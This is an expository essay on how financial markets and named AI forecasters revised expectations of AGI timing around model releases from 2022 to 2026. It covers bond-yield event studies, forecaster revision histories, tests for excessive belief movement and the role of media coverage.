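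The risk of extinction affects interest rates through *ρ*, which includes the chance of not living to enjoy one's savings. If people came to believe that humanity had a 5% chance of dying out each year, lenders would want about five percentage points more interest, regardless of growth.

Real interest rates were much lower than this when Chow and colleagues wrote. The rate on 30-year US bonds ended 2022 at 1.6%, and no rate in their data had ever exceeded 5%. They concluded that either AI was unlikely to transform the world in the next 30 to 50 years or financial markets were badly wrong. If markets were wrong, anyone who expected transformative AI soon could make money by betting on higher rates.

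Their argument is about the level of interest rates, while an event study measures changes, but it still implies that a release that makes AGI seem closer should push yields up. However, Andrews and Farboodi found that such releases came with lower yields.

They fitted a simple model built on the same logic to see what the fall would mean if the theory were right. In it, the average release lowered long-run real rates by about 0.098 percentage points. With *σ* at 2, that could mean investors had cut their forecast of annual growth by half as much, 0.049 points. Or it could mean they had lowered their estimate of the annual chance of an extreme outcome, either extinction or an abundance so great that money loses its use, by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, the growth forecast would have fallen by about a point and a half, or the estimated annual chance of an extreme outcome by almost three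 points. The second figure is hard to believe, because investors would have had to start with an estimate of at least 3% a year.

Bond prices are also evidence against extreme outcomes being the whole explanation. Human extinction would make an ordinary government bond and an inflation-protected one with the same maturity date equally worthless, so a change in that risk alone would move both prices by the same proportion. Around releases, long-dated ordinary bonds gained value relative to inflation-protected ones, so investors must also have changed their minds about something else, perhaps inflation.

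Andrews and Farboodi think their simple model may be the problem, and discuss several ways in which good news about AI could lower yields:

- The gains from AI may go mainly to people who own shares. Those who hold safe bonds might expect to earn less from their work and save more as a precaution.
- Rich households save a larger share of what they have. If AI makes them richer, they will have more to lend, which pushes interest rates down.
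- Faster growth would bring in more tax and make US government debt safer, so lenders would accept a lower return. But the price of insurance against a US default barely moved around releases, which is evidence against this explanation.

Chow and colleagues had anticipated an objection based on inequality. They replied that the wealthy have the most influence on asset prices, so rates would rise even if only a small elite expected to become extremely rich, because that elite would want to spend its future wealth early. They added that an economy could not grow by 30% a year without benefiting nearly everyone. The disagreement is therefore about whether rich people who expect to become much richer spend more today or save more. If they save more, falling yields are compatible with short timelines, and the low rates of 2022 are weaker evidence that AGI is far off.

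None of these mechanisms explains why yields did not *rise* around the other 13 releases. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that investors may not have seen those releases as bad news, and cite the small average rise in the chance of human-level AI by 2040. The drift of the median with time also supports this explanation, because it may have put some neutral releases in the "later" group by default.

### Open models and the opposite result

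All the models on Andrews and Farboodi's main list are closed, meaning customers can use them only through the company that made them. Developers of open models publish the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, so anyone can download, modify and run the model. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren (2026) repeated the event study with 47 releases up to August 2025, 24 of them closed and 23 open. The open models included ones from Meta, the French company Mistral and the Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek.

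Between the tenth and fifteenth trading days after a closed release, 30-year yields were 13 to 18 basis points lower than at the start of the window, while after an open release they were 11 to 15 basis points higher. The rise is less certain than the fall, and in some checks it was indistinguishable from the general trend, but the gap between closed and open releases appeared in most of the checks. Across both types together, the average change was close to zero.

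This removes one implausible feature of the earlier finding. As Björkegren notes, the first version of Andrews and Farboodi's paper implied that the models released in 2023 and 2024 had left long-term yields, which averaged about 4.25% at the time, 1.5 percentage points lower than they would otherwise have been. If open models push yields up by a similar amount, the total effect of AI releases could be small.

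By Björkegren's estimates, about 70% of the fall in the 30-year yield around closed-model releases came before the launch. The yield was down 12.2 basis points on the day before release and 17.6 by the fifteenth trading day after it. Leaks could explain this, but the few testers with early access are a small group to move one of the world's largest markets. The timing would also look the same if something unrelated tended to lower yields before these launches.

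Björkegren found that AGI forecasts on Metaculus shifted in much the same way around open and closed model releases, while yields moved in opposite directions. This is his most awkward result for anyone who uses Metaculus to gauge AI news. He also divided all 47 releases by whether the AGI date had moved earlier or later, and found no meaningful difference in how yields responded. A model's Arena score and its distance from the best model of the day didn't matter either. Among open models, it made no clear difference whether the developer was Chinese.

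### Why the two studies disagree

| | Andrews and Farboodi | Björkegren |
|---|---|---|
| Releases | 30 dates, closed models | 47 models, 24 closed and 23 open |
| Last release | December 2025 | August 2025 |
| Main comparison | AGI date moved earlier or later | Closed or open |
| Yields around all releases | Fell | No clear change |
| Link between yields and AGI date | Strong in the shorter window, weak in the longer | None clear |

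The overall results differ because the samples differ. Almost half of the releases in Björkegren's sample are open models, and their effect cancels that of the closed ones. The studies agree on closed models, but 19 of his 24 closed releases are also on the other study's list with the same date, so the agreement is weaker confirmation than it would be if the samples were independent.

Mixing closed and open models could also hide a link between yields and AGI forecasts. If impressive closed models lower yields and impressive open ones raise them, a researcher who groups both as "good news" will find an average effect near zero, even though investors reacted to every release. When Björkegren looked at each type separately, closed releases that brought the forecast AGI date forward came with a larger fall in yields, and open ones with a very slightly larger rise. He calls these estimates extremely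 imprecise, so they neither confirm nor contradict the link that Andrews and Farboodi found.

Andrews and Farboodi partly tested the effect of a broader sample by adding Meta and DeepSeek, for a total of 44 release dates. Yields still fell around releases that brought the forecast AGI date forward, but the result was less statistically significant. They did not add Mistral, Alibaba or the open models from Google and OpenAI, and they grouped releases by how the forecast changed rather than by license.

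Methods account for some of the remaining difference. Björkegren compared two groups, "earlier" and "later", so a shift of one week counted the same as a shift of one year. The ranking test keeps the order of the shifts, so it has a better chance of finding a relationship. Small choices about dates can also matter. Andrews and Farboodi date xAI's Grok 1.5 to 15 May 2024, while Björkegren dates it to 28 March, so their 15-day windows for the model do not overlap.

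The fall in yields around releases of closed models is better supported than the claim that yields follow AGI forecasts. That claim rests on one study and mostly on one window length, which is too little evidence to treat Metaculus revisions as a summary of what investors learn from a release.

### Before and after o3

Neither list includes what may have been the biggest surprise of the period, OpenAI's December 2024 announcement of test scores for a new model called o3. December doesn't count as a release date because the full model wasn't released until the following April. The announcement came during a survey of AI forecasts. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports answers collected from 421 people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, and compares those who answered before the announcement with those who answered after it. According to the AI Futures Project's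 *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, 138 people on the survey's leaderboard answered before the announcement and 275 after.

The survey asked what would happen by the end of 2025. Five of its eight questions were about benchmarks, and the announcement changed the best known scores on some much more than on others, as figures from Epoch AI show:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Best score before o3 | Best score after o3 | Median forecast, all respondents |
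|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 2% | 24% | 40% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software problems | 55% | 71.7% | 88% |
| RE-Bench | Machine learning research tasks | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.1 |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 35% | 62% |
| OSWorld | Using a computer | 24.5% | 24.5% | 60% |

FrontierMath forecasts rose the most clearly. Epoch AI reports that the median forecast was about 30 points below the eventual result of 40.7% before the announcement and about 10 points above it afterward, which means it rose from roughly 10% to roughly 50%. By the end of 2024, o3 had already beaten the score that people who answered in early December had forecast for the end of 2025.

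A 40-point jump in forecasts after a 22-point surprise looks like an overreaction in percentage points, but not in odds. In percentage points, the earlier group expected a gain of about 8 over the following year and the later group expected about 26. Odds are a better measure because benchmark scores tend to rise slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again near the top. Going from 2% to 10% multiplies the odds of solving a problem by about 5.4, while going from 24% to 50% multiplies them by about 3.2, so by this measure the people who had seen o3's score expected less further progress than the people who hadn't.

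The later group overshot, but it came much closer than the earlier one, as one would expect if forecasters were responding to evidence. The evidence itself may explain some of the overshoot. The 24% came from OpenAI's own testing, and o3's best score in Epoch AI's tests was about 18.7%.

The announcement was less surprising on SWE-bench Verified than the table suggests. OpenAI had reached 71.7% by giving o3 five attempts at each problem, while the survey counted only first attempts. By that standard, the record had risen from 55% to 62% during December. Some respondents who explained their answers were still basing them on the 55% figure.

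o3 provided almost no direct evidence about performance on RE-Bench, Cybench and OSWorld, so the forecasts for these benchmarks are a useful comparison. If only the mathematics and coding forecasts had risen, respondents would have been reacting to specific scores. Binksmith and colleagues report that forecasts made later were generally more bullish, including on RE-Bench, where the best known score had hardly changed. Respondents could reasonably have inferred that a model so much better at mathematics and coding would also be better at machine learning research, but general excitement would have had the same effect.

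The other three questions were less directly related to o3's scores. They asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings for its models in four areas, how much combined revenue OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would have, and how many Americans would call technology the country's most important problem. The last question could best distinguish between the two explanations, because better mathematics scores give little reason to expect more public worry within a year. A large rise in those forecasts would suggest that excitement had moved them well beyond what the evidence supported.

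Respondents also gave a date for high-level machine intelligence. The survey defined this as AI that does every cognitive task better and more cheaply than people, which is a lower bar than ESPAI's because it leaves out physical work. Binksmith and colleagues compared answers from before and after o3 only for the questions about 2025, so the survey shows that o3 changed what people expected from the next twelve months, but not whether it changed when they expected AGI.

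The groups who answered before and after the o3 announcement also differed in other ways. Several weeks after the survey opened, its organizers updated the reference scores beside the questions. Later respondents therefore saw higher starting points, which may have led them to give higher answers even if they had never heard of o3. The groups also contained different people. Daniel Kokotajlo, for instance, answered before the announcement, and his AI Futures Project colleague Thomas Larsen answered after it. Keen followers of AI may have replied in the first few days, while others may have come to the survey because of the news about o3, so part of the gap between the groups may have existed before the announcement.

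## How named forecasters have revised their dates

Different people answered the survey before and after the o3 announcement. Forecasters who publish dated revisions under their own names make it possible to follow the same person's views over time, and most explain what changed their minds. One of the longest records comes from the AI Futures Project, where Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland have reconstructed their past median dates for AGI from old posts, surveys and conversations.

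### From 2070 to 2027, then back to 2030

By AGI they mean top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI).

| When | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | |
| November 2020 | 2030 | |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| December 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
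| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

The early entries are rough. In 2018 Kokotajlo gave a 30% chance of human-level AI by 2040, which the AI Futures Project converts to "maybe" a median of 2070. The 20-year jump during 2020 also involves a change in the event being forecast, because that November he wrote that "the point of no return" had about an even chance of coming by 2030.

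Some of the later revisions follow evidence closely. Lifland moved from 2060 to 2050 in 2022 after AI systems beat his forecasts on two benchmarks, MATH and MMLU. In December 2024 he moved to 2032, partly because models had scored higher than he would have guessed on RE-Bench. But he no longer remembers exactly why he moved from 2038 to 2035 earlier that year, though he thinks it was at least partly from "spending a bunch of time around people with shorter timelines".

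Both men pushed their dates back during 2025. Kokotajlo first moved his from 2027 to 2028 in February, after Lifland and another researcher, Nikola Jurkovic, convinced him that AI might beat benchmarks and still be far from doing real research. He suspected he was open to the argument because gains from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, had slowed. By August his date was the end of 2029, and he mentioned having had a good conversation with Ryan Greenblatt the day before.

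Part of Lifland's shift came from fixing his own model. In AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025), one version of the model from April 2025 gave him a median of 2027 for a superhuman coder, with an 80% interval of 2025 to 2039. An updated version in May gave 2029, with an interval of 2026 to 2052. AI can't have changed enough in a month to justify two extra years, so nearly all of that shift must have come from changes to the model.

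### Three updates in 2026

In 2026 the group began publishing regular updates. The first two focus on the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | |
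| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the April change mainly to METR's time horizons. After adding results for new models and switching to METR's revised test suite, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. The group also cited the popularity of coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code, which had reached annualized revenue of over $2.5 billion nine months after its release.

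Kokotajlo also made another judgment-based change, lowering his requirement for an Automated Coder from completing three-year tasks 80% of the time to completing one-year tasks at the same rate, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Cutting the task length to a third removes about 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months at four months per doubling. On a plain extrapolation, roughly a third of his 18-month revision came from lowering the requirement rather than from measuring faster progress.

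In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added two more ways to estimate a date. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, their favorite, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they assume that the excess over 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months for the excess, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

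The date is sensitive to the current uplift from AI, which nobody knows well. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, but METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff, surveyed in April, estimated their own uplift at about 4. If the other two numbers stay the same, an uplift of 1.2 gives a date of spring 2029, and an uplift of 4 gives autumn 2027.

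The time horizon, revenue and uplift methods produced similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as some reason to be more confident. The three authors say in a note that they tried not to look at the results while choosing parameters, but may still have been subconsciously biased toward ones that confirmed their existing views.

From August, the forecasters' dates also explicitly assume that AI companies go as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown. Earlier forecasts had been vague on this, though some of the forecasters had already assumed it. For the others, this clarification alone would make their dates earlier.

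The November revision was much larger and came five days after METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small METR team had spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks roughly twice as fast as before, and tentatively guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

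Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive of the three, had given an effect that large by November a chance of under 4%. At that time, he thought there was a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. Now the whole group thought one would probably arrive in 2027.

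They reached that view using several methods. Extending the recent pace linearly gave July or September 2027, depending on whether they allowed for uncertainty about the model's parameters. Extrapolating from staff's reports of their own productivity gave mid-2028. They also ran their existing model many times and kept only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026, which gave a median of February 2027. When they also required those runs to show a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May, the date moved later, because this meant the speed-up had been growing less steeply than in most of the runs they had first kept.

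The February 2027 date depends on taking the 1.7 at face value. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling on a multiplicative scale, its share is 2^0.8, or about 1.7. But Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's estimate of the overall acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks. Including models from other companies lowers the estimate to 1.4, which would make AI's share about 1.3. Someone who trusted the August model should have settled on a figure below 1.7, because a noisy measurement of something they had thought very unlikely is more often too high than too low.

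Outsiders also can't check much of the case, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

### Greenblatt, Sentinel and the overdue update

In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt moved his forecast to a later date, even though METR's time horizon had doubled about every 135 days that year, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 over the longer run. He had thought a bigger jump was plausible, to models that could do eight-hour tasks half the time, but GPT-5 fell well short of that.

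His post for Redwood Research explains his new figure, a 15% chance of full automation of AI research by the start of 2029. He expected the length of tasks AI can complete to double about every 170 days from then on. At that rate, it would be four years before AI could complete month-long tasks 80% of the time. Reaching that level by the start of 2028 would require a doubling every 96 days, which he thought was about 25% likely. Even then, he thought, automating all of research engineering would probably take well over another year, and automating the rest of AI research somewhat longer.

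When Greenblatt moved his forecast to an earlier date in 2026, he was equally specific about what he had got wrong. He had expected AI to manage tasks about four times as long as those in METR's suite when the results were easy and cheap to check. In his later post for Redwood Research, he estimated the factor at around 20.

In November 2026, the forecasting group Sentinel also moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026). Three years is a large revision for a group, because disagreement among members usually limits how far a combined forecast moves.

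The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of these changes but thought many forecasters should have made them months earlier. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) asked what anyone had expected a METR report from inside Anthropic to find, given what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying about their own pace. He also worried that some people were now overreacting, and put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

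### Fifteen forecasters on one chart

FutureSearch compared how 15 forecasters changed their dates between 2023 and April 2026. Most moved their dates earlier between 2023 and early 2025, with a few exceptions such as Tamay Besiroglu. Most then moved them later during 2025, including the Metaculus community, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the forecaster Peter Wildeford. Only Benjamin Todd moved his date earlier that year. Between January and April 2026, everyone who revised their date moved it earlier.

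The agreement in 2026 is weaker evidence than it seems. The chart includes only forecasters who had published at least two precise forecasts with some range of uncertainty. FutureSearch prefers these people because it thinks they have the best track records, but the rule also selects people who follow AI closely enough to keep revising. Someone who looked at the same evidence in early 2026 and saw no reason to change their forecast had less reason to publish, and "everyone who revised" excludes them.

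The forecasters also learn from one another. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen belong to the AI Futures Project. Jurkovic helped develop the argument that led Kokotajlo to revise his date in February 2025. FutureSearch, which has its own line on the chart, supplied three forecasters for *AI 2027*. A third of the 15 entries therefore come from people who had worked together on the same questions. Several of the other forecasters follow the same METR benchmark.

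The forecasters also aren't all predicting the same thing, and FutureSearch's shared definition of AGI fits some of their forecasts only loosely. If each person keeps to one definition, this mismatch affects the predicted dates more than the direction of revisions. The chart also rounds the forecasts to four points in time, so some revisions shown in late 2025 were made in January 2026.

### Why revisions should be hard to predict

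If forecasters move their dates in the same direction for a year at a time, as in the three phases, they might be able to predict their next revision, and in that case they should make it now. FutureSearch's author says, half-jokingly, that he knows which way he will move his date next.

A forecaster who gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving by the end of 2035, but expects next month's evidence to raise this to 50%, already has reason to say 50%. More generally, a rational forecaster's probability today must equal the average of the probabilities she might give tomorrow, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Mathematicians call a series with this property a martingale.

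The rule applies to the average and allows her to guess which direction is more likely. Suppose that she is at 30% and sees a 90% chance of an uneventful year, which would lower her to 27%. She sees a 10% chance of a breakthrough, which would raise her to 57%. The average is still 30%:

0.9 × 27% + 0.1 × 57% = 30%

She will probably lower her estimate, but if she raised it, the change would be nine times as large. Greenblatt was in a similar position in 2025, when a year without a big jump in AI capabilities was bound to lower the probability he gave to early automation.

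A run of revisions in the same direction can suggest a mistake, but it doesn't prove one. Lifland moved his median date earlier in five successive revisions between 2021 and April 2025. He may have reacted too little to each piece of evidence and had to catch up later, or AI progress may have surprised him several times in a row.

### A date that slips by itself

The martingale rule holds for a forecaster's probability of AGI by a fixed year, but not for the median date, which can move predictably even if the forecaster is perfectly rational.

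Consider someone who thinks AGI has a 7% chance of arriving in any given year, however long it has already taken. The chance that it has still not arrived after *n* years is 0.93 multiplied by itself *n* times. This reaches one half when

*n* = ln 0.5 ÷ ln 0.93 ≈ 9.6

The median is always about ten years away. If AGI doesn't arrive, the forecast develops like this:

| At the start of | Median date | Chance of AGI before 2037 |
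|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Mid-2036 | 52% |
| 2028 | Mid-2037 | 48% |
| 2029 | Mid-2038 | 44% |
| 2032 | Mid-2041 | 30% |

The expert's view of the technology has not changed, but their predicted date for AGI moves one year later every year, so a journalist could report each time that the expert had pushed AGI back again.

The probability in the right-hand column also falls each year, but only because the table leaves out the futures in which AGI arrives. At the start of 2027, there is a 7% chance that AGI will arrive that year, which would raise the probability to 100%, and a 93% chance that the probability will fall to 48%. The average of these is 52%, the same as at the start of the year. The median date, however, moves about four months later on average, because there is a 93% chance that it will move a year later and a 7% chance that AGI will arrive about nine years before the median.

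Kokotajlo's median moved about three and a half years later between January 2025 and January 2026. If he had held a constant yearly chance of AGI, his median would still have moved one year later, because a year had passed without it. His median stayed at 2027 from the end of 2022 to the start of 2025, so he must have become slightly more bullish to keep the same date as two years passed without AGI. The 2026 revisions moved dates earlier, against this drift, so they understate how far opinion moved.

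### A test for too much movement

Forecasters who react to every headline should change their minds often without getting any closer to an answer. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, turn this idea into a test. They measure movement by squaring each change in a probability and adding up the squares. They measure uncertainty as *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 when *p* is 50% and zero when the forecaster is certain. For a rational forecaster, expected movement over any period must equal the expected fall in uncertainty:

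E[sum of (*p*ₜ₊₁ − *p*ₜ)²] = E[*p*(1 − *p*) at the start − *p*(1 − *p*) at the end]

The proof is that, for a single revision, movement minus the fall in uncertainty equals (2*p*ₜ − 1)(*p*ₜ − *p*ₜ₊₁). The forecaster knows the first factor before the news arrives, and the second must average zero because of the martingale rule.

Two coin tosses illustrate the equality. Before the first toss, the chance of two heads is 25%, so uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75, or 3/16. If the first coin lands tails, the chance falls to zero, a movement of 1/16. If it lands heads, the chance rises to 50% and then goes to either zero or 100%, a total movement of 5/16. These two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, the same as the initial uncertainty.

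Now take an invented forecaster who gives four successive probabilities of AGI by 2035:

| Probability | Change | Change squared | *p*(1 − *p*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | | | 0.21 |
| 0.50 | +0.20 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| 0.35 | −0.15 | 0.0225 | 0.2275 |
| 0.60 | +0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.24 |

Total movement is 0.125. Uncertainty should on average have fallen by the same amount, but it rose by 0.03, so the excess movement is 0.155.

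Movement equals the fall in uncertainty only on average across all possible outcomes. Someone forecasting whether two coins will both land heads, who sees heads and then tails, goes from 25% to 50% to zero. Their movement is 5/16 and their uncertainty falls by only 3/16, although they have made no mistake. Uncertainty can also rise for good reasons. Asked whether another year of data would make their forecasts more certain, the AI Futures Project replied that it should in expectation, "or else we're messing something up". But if progress looked slower, they might become less certain, because their probability would spread over more distant years.

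A single series of forecasts would have to be very erratic to establish that the forecaster was irrational. Under Augenblick and Rabin's formula, a rational forecaster who starts at 30% has at most a 5% chance of total movement (the sum of squared changes) above about 2.5 by the time the question resolves. Reaching that level would take around 40 swings of 25 percentage points each. A single series can never establish that a forecaster revised too little, because a rational forecaster may have received a long series of tiny, reassuring signals.

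### What the test finds, and why AGI is a hard case

The test becomes useful with many separate questions. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to a geopolitical forecasting project that ran from 2011 to 2014 and collected 593,218 forecasts from 3,408 people on 291 events. Movement in the forecasts was 20% greater than the fall in uncertainty justified. Random slips in reporting would have to be implausibly large to explain this. About 64% of forecasters moved too much, and those who did so in the first half of a year tended to do so in the second, so moving too much seems to be a lasting habit in some people.

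Prices on the betting exchange Betfair showed much less excess movement, about 5% across 286,257 sporting events. It fell close to zero after the researchers removed very rapid price changes that looked like trading noise. Betfair traders can profit by betting against an overreaction, whereas the geopolitical forecasters were paid for taking part but not for accuracy.

We can't assume that AGI forecasts also move 20% too much, because forecasters had many separate chances to be right or wrong about geopolitical events and have roughly one with AGI. Their estimates of the chance of AGI by 2030, AGI by 2035 and an Automated Coder by 2028 all rise when a model does unexpectedly well. Different people's forecasts also rise together, since they read the same METR reports and sometimes each other's drafts. A hundred such forecasts would therefore follow nearly the same path. If they all swing too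 far, forecasters may be overreacting, or the AI news in 2025 may have happened to be misleading and they responded to it sensibly.

The published forecasts that allow a calculation show nothing alarming. Greenblatt's chance of full automation of AI research by the start of 2029 went from 25% to 15% and then to a little under 30%. His total movement was about 0.03, while his uncertainty rose by about 0.02. A rational forecaster starting at 25% would expect total movement of about 0.19 by the time the answer is known, so his movement so far is only a small part of that. Some of his movement may be noise, since he described his numbers as not very stable. If a forecaster's reported probability typically differs from their considered view by five percentage points, this noise adds about 0.005 to excess movement with every revision.

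The test is uninformative about Kokotajlo's revision of November 2026, whatever its size. He had previously given a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. At 50%, the factor (2*p*ₜ − 1) is zero, so excess movement is zero whatever the next forecast is.

Most forecasters publish a date instead of a probability, which makes it even harder to test whether their revisions are rational. Augenblick and Rabin prove that when people report only the expected value of something, any sequence of values could be rational, however erratic, because a small chance of an extreme outcome can justify almost any change. A median date has the same weakness, and it also tends to move later as time passes. Forecasts would be easier to check if forecasters gave the chance of AGI by each of several years and used the same years in every update.

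A forecaster could score well on the test while making two opposite errors. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. Overreaction produces too much movement in a forecast and underreaction too little, so the two can cancel out. An AGI forecaster with both habits would shift a little too far after each minor model release, but not far enough when AI began to speed up its own development. That would fit Mowshowitz's complaint that the revisions of November 2026 were months overdue.

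## Whether media attention explains the changes

According to the attention hypothesis, forecasters who overreact to minor model releases may be reacting to the news coverage. Heavy coverage makes AI progress vivid, so people may bring their AGI dates forward by more than the results justify, or push them back too far when the coverage is gloomy. But even a perfectly rational forecaster might revise on a day of heavy coverage, because most people hear about AI results from the news.

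A simple equation separates the two influences on a forecast:

shift in date = *a* × surprise + *b* × coverage

Surprise is how far a result was above or below what the forecaster expected. Coverage is the number of articles that describe fast progress minus the number that describe a slowdown. *b* is zero if forecasters respond only to results, and positive if the attention hypothesis is right.

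Estimating *b* is hard because a major advance produces both a surprise and a lot of coverage. The table shows five invented releases and how many months earlier the forecast date would move under each explanation.

| Release | Surprise | Articles | Shift if forecasters follow results | Shift if they follow headlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine update | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Good model | 1 | 300 | 3 | 3 |
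| Breakthrough | 2 | 500 | 6 | 6 |
| Overhyped model | 0 | 500 | 0 | 6 |
| Obscure breakthrough | 2 | 100 | 6 | 0 |

For the routine update, the good model and the breakthrough, the two explanations predict identical shifts. A researcher who had only those three releases and compared the shifts with the number of articles would find that every extra 100 articles moved the date by a month and a half, even if no forecaster had ever read a newspaper. In general, comparing shifts with coverage alone gives

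*b* + *a* × Cov(surprise, coverage) ÷ Var(coverage)

instead of *b*. If forecasters follow only results, *a* is 3 and *b* is 0 in this example. The ratio is 0.5 per 100 articles, which produces the spurious month and a half. Adding the overhyped model and the obscure breakthrough brings the covariance to zero, and the estimate falls to its true value.

A correlation between coverage and forecasts can't show whether media attention explains the changes. Better tests are whether shifts in forecasts reverse once coverage fades, and whether forecasts follow publicity or measured capability when the two would imply different forecasts. If attention matters, coverage should also move casual forecasters more than people who follow the technical results closely and already know most of what a news story contains.

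### GPT-5 and its name

GPT-5, which OpenAI launched in August 2025, had a time horizon right on METR's existing exponential trend. But Transformer's *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences* reports that the popular story after the launch became one of an inevitable AI slowdown. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, called predictions of mass job loss "as overhyped as AGI itself".

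Part of the disappointment came from the name. In *GPT-5*, a post about the launch, Wildeford called the model "an incremental step in benchmarks" that should disappoint only people with unrealistic expectations. He also repeated a rumor that OpenAI had considered using the name for GPT-4.5, o1 and o3, but decided that each fell short. If OpenAI had used it for o3, the public would have seen a big jump under a famous name and then a routine update in August, though AI's capabilities would have been the same. Forecasts based on results should not depend on which model got the name.

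Many forecasters moved their dates later during 2025, as the attention hypothesis predicts. But learning from the evidence would also explain this, because some of them, including Greenblatt, had allowed for a jump above the trend that didn't happen. To separate the two explanations, one could ask forecasters who had said before the launch that they expected GPT-5 to land on the trend. The result gave them no reason to change their dates, so if they also moved them later, the coverage would be a likely cause.

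Metaculus shows little sign of a sudden slump. The median forecast date for weakly general AI slipped by 68 days between June and September, which the passage of time alone could explain. It slipped by another six months by the end of October, well after GPT-5 launched, though this could still be a delayed response. Andrews and Farboodi expect Metaculus to react more slowly than financial markets because its users aren't betting money.

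The shift to later dates didn't quickly reverse either. The median for general AI moved only two months earlier between the end of October and late February 2026. By the time it returned to 2030, METR had published much longer time horizons and coding agents had become widely popular, so forecasters had new results to respond to. This is evidence against a brief change in mood, but a longer one is still possible because newspaper coverage of AI may have stayed gloomy all winter. Without a count of articles, there is no way to tell when that coverage faded.

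### The quiet rise of early 2022

One of the steepest changes in Metaculus forecasts came before ChatGPT made AI a daily news topic at the end of 2022, which suggests that media attention was not the main cause. The forecast probability of human-level AI before 2040 had drifted up and down since 2016. According to Andrews and Farboodi, it then rose steeply and almost without interruption from January to June 2022. It rose again after ChatGPT came out in November.

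Eli Lifland revised his AGI timeline in the same year, after AI systems beat his forecasts on two benchmarks. This suggests a technical cause, since newspapers rarely report scores on either benchmark. His case resembles the obscure breakthrough in the table, where only forecasters who follow results rather than headlines should revise.

Media attention is a poor explanation for the first rise on Metaculus, which began in January 2022. OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 attracted wide interest in April, and a Google engineer's claim that a chatbot was sentient made headlines around the world in June. New users may have contributed to the first rise, but they would have had to arrive before this publicity. Attention could still have added to the second rise, after ChatGPT.

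Newspaper coverage may also be the wrong kind of attention to measure. METR's time horizon graph is little known to the general public, but Transformer reports that many observers consider it the most important measure of AI progress. A chart that everyone in a small community is discussing could cause an overreaction without appearing in a newspaper, and researchers who counted only newspaper articles would mistake that overreaction for learning.

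### Who moves most

When LEAP repeatedly asked about AI's long-term impact, superforecasters raised their expectations most and the public least. This is the best evidence on whether casual forecasters change their views more than well-informed ones. If headlines sway superforecasters less than the public, the attention hypothesis predicts the opposite result. But superforecasters who answer monthly surveys about AI for a forecasting institute may also read far more AI news than the average member of the public, so they may have been the most exposed group as well as the best informed.

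Comparing the community date with the estimate that Metaculus retired in 2024, which favored users with good records, could have provided a cleaner test. If the community date had moved sharply after a famous launch and the other estimate had not, that would have suggested that attention was influencing the less accurate users. Anyone with the individual forecasts could still make this comparison.

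### Measuring coverage alongside opinion

In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2016) searched more than three million *New York Times* articles published from 1986 to 2016. They found over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots, and paid three people to rate each one for optimism and for particular hopes and fears.

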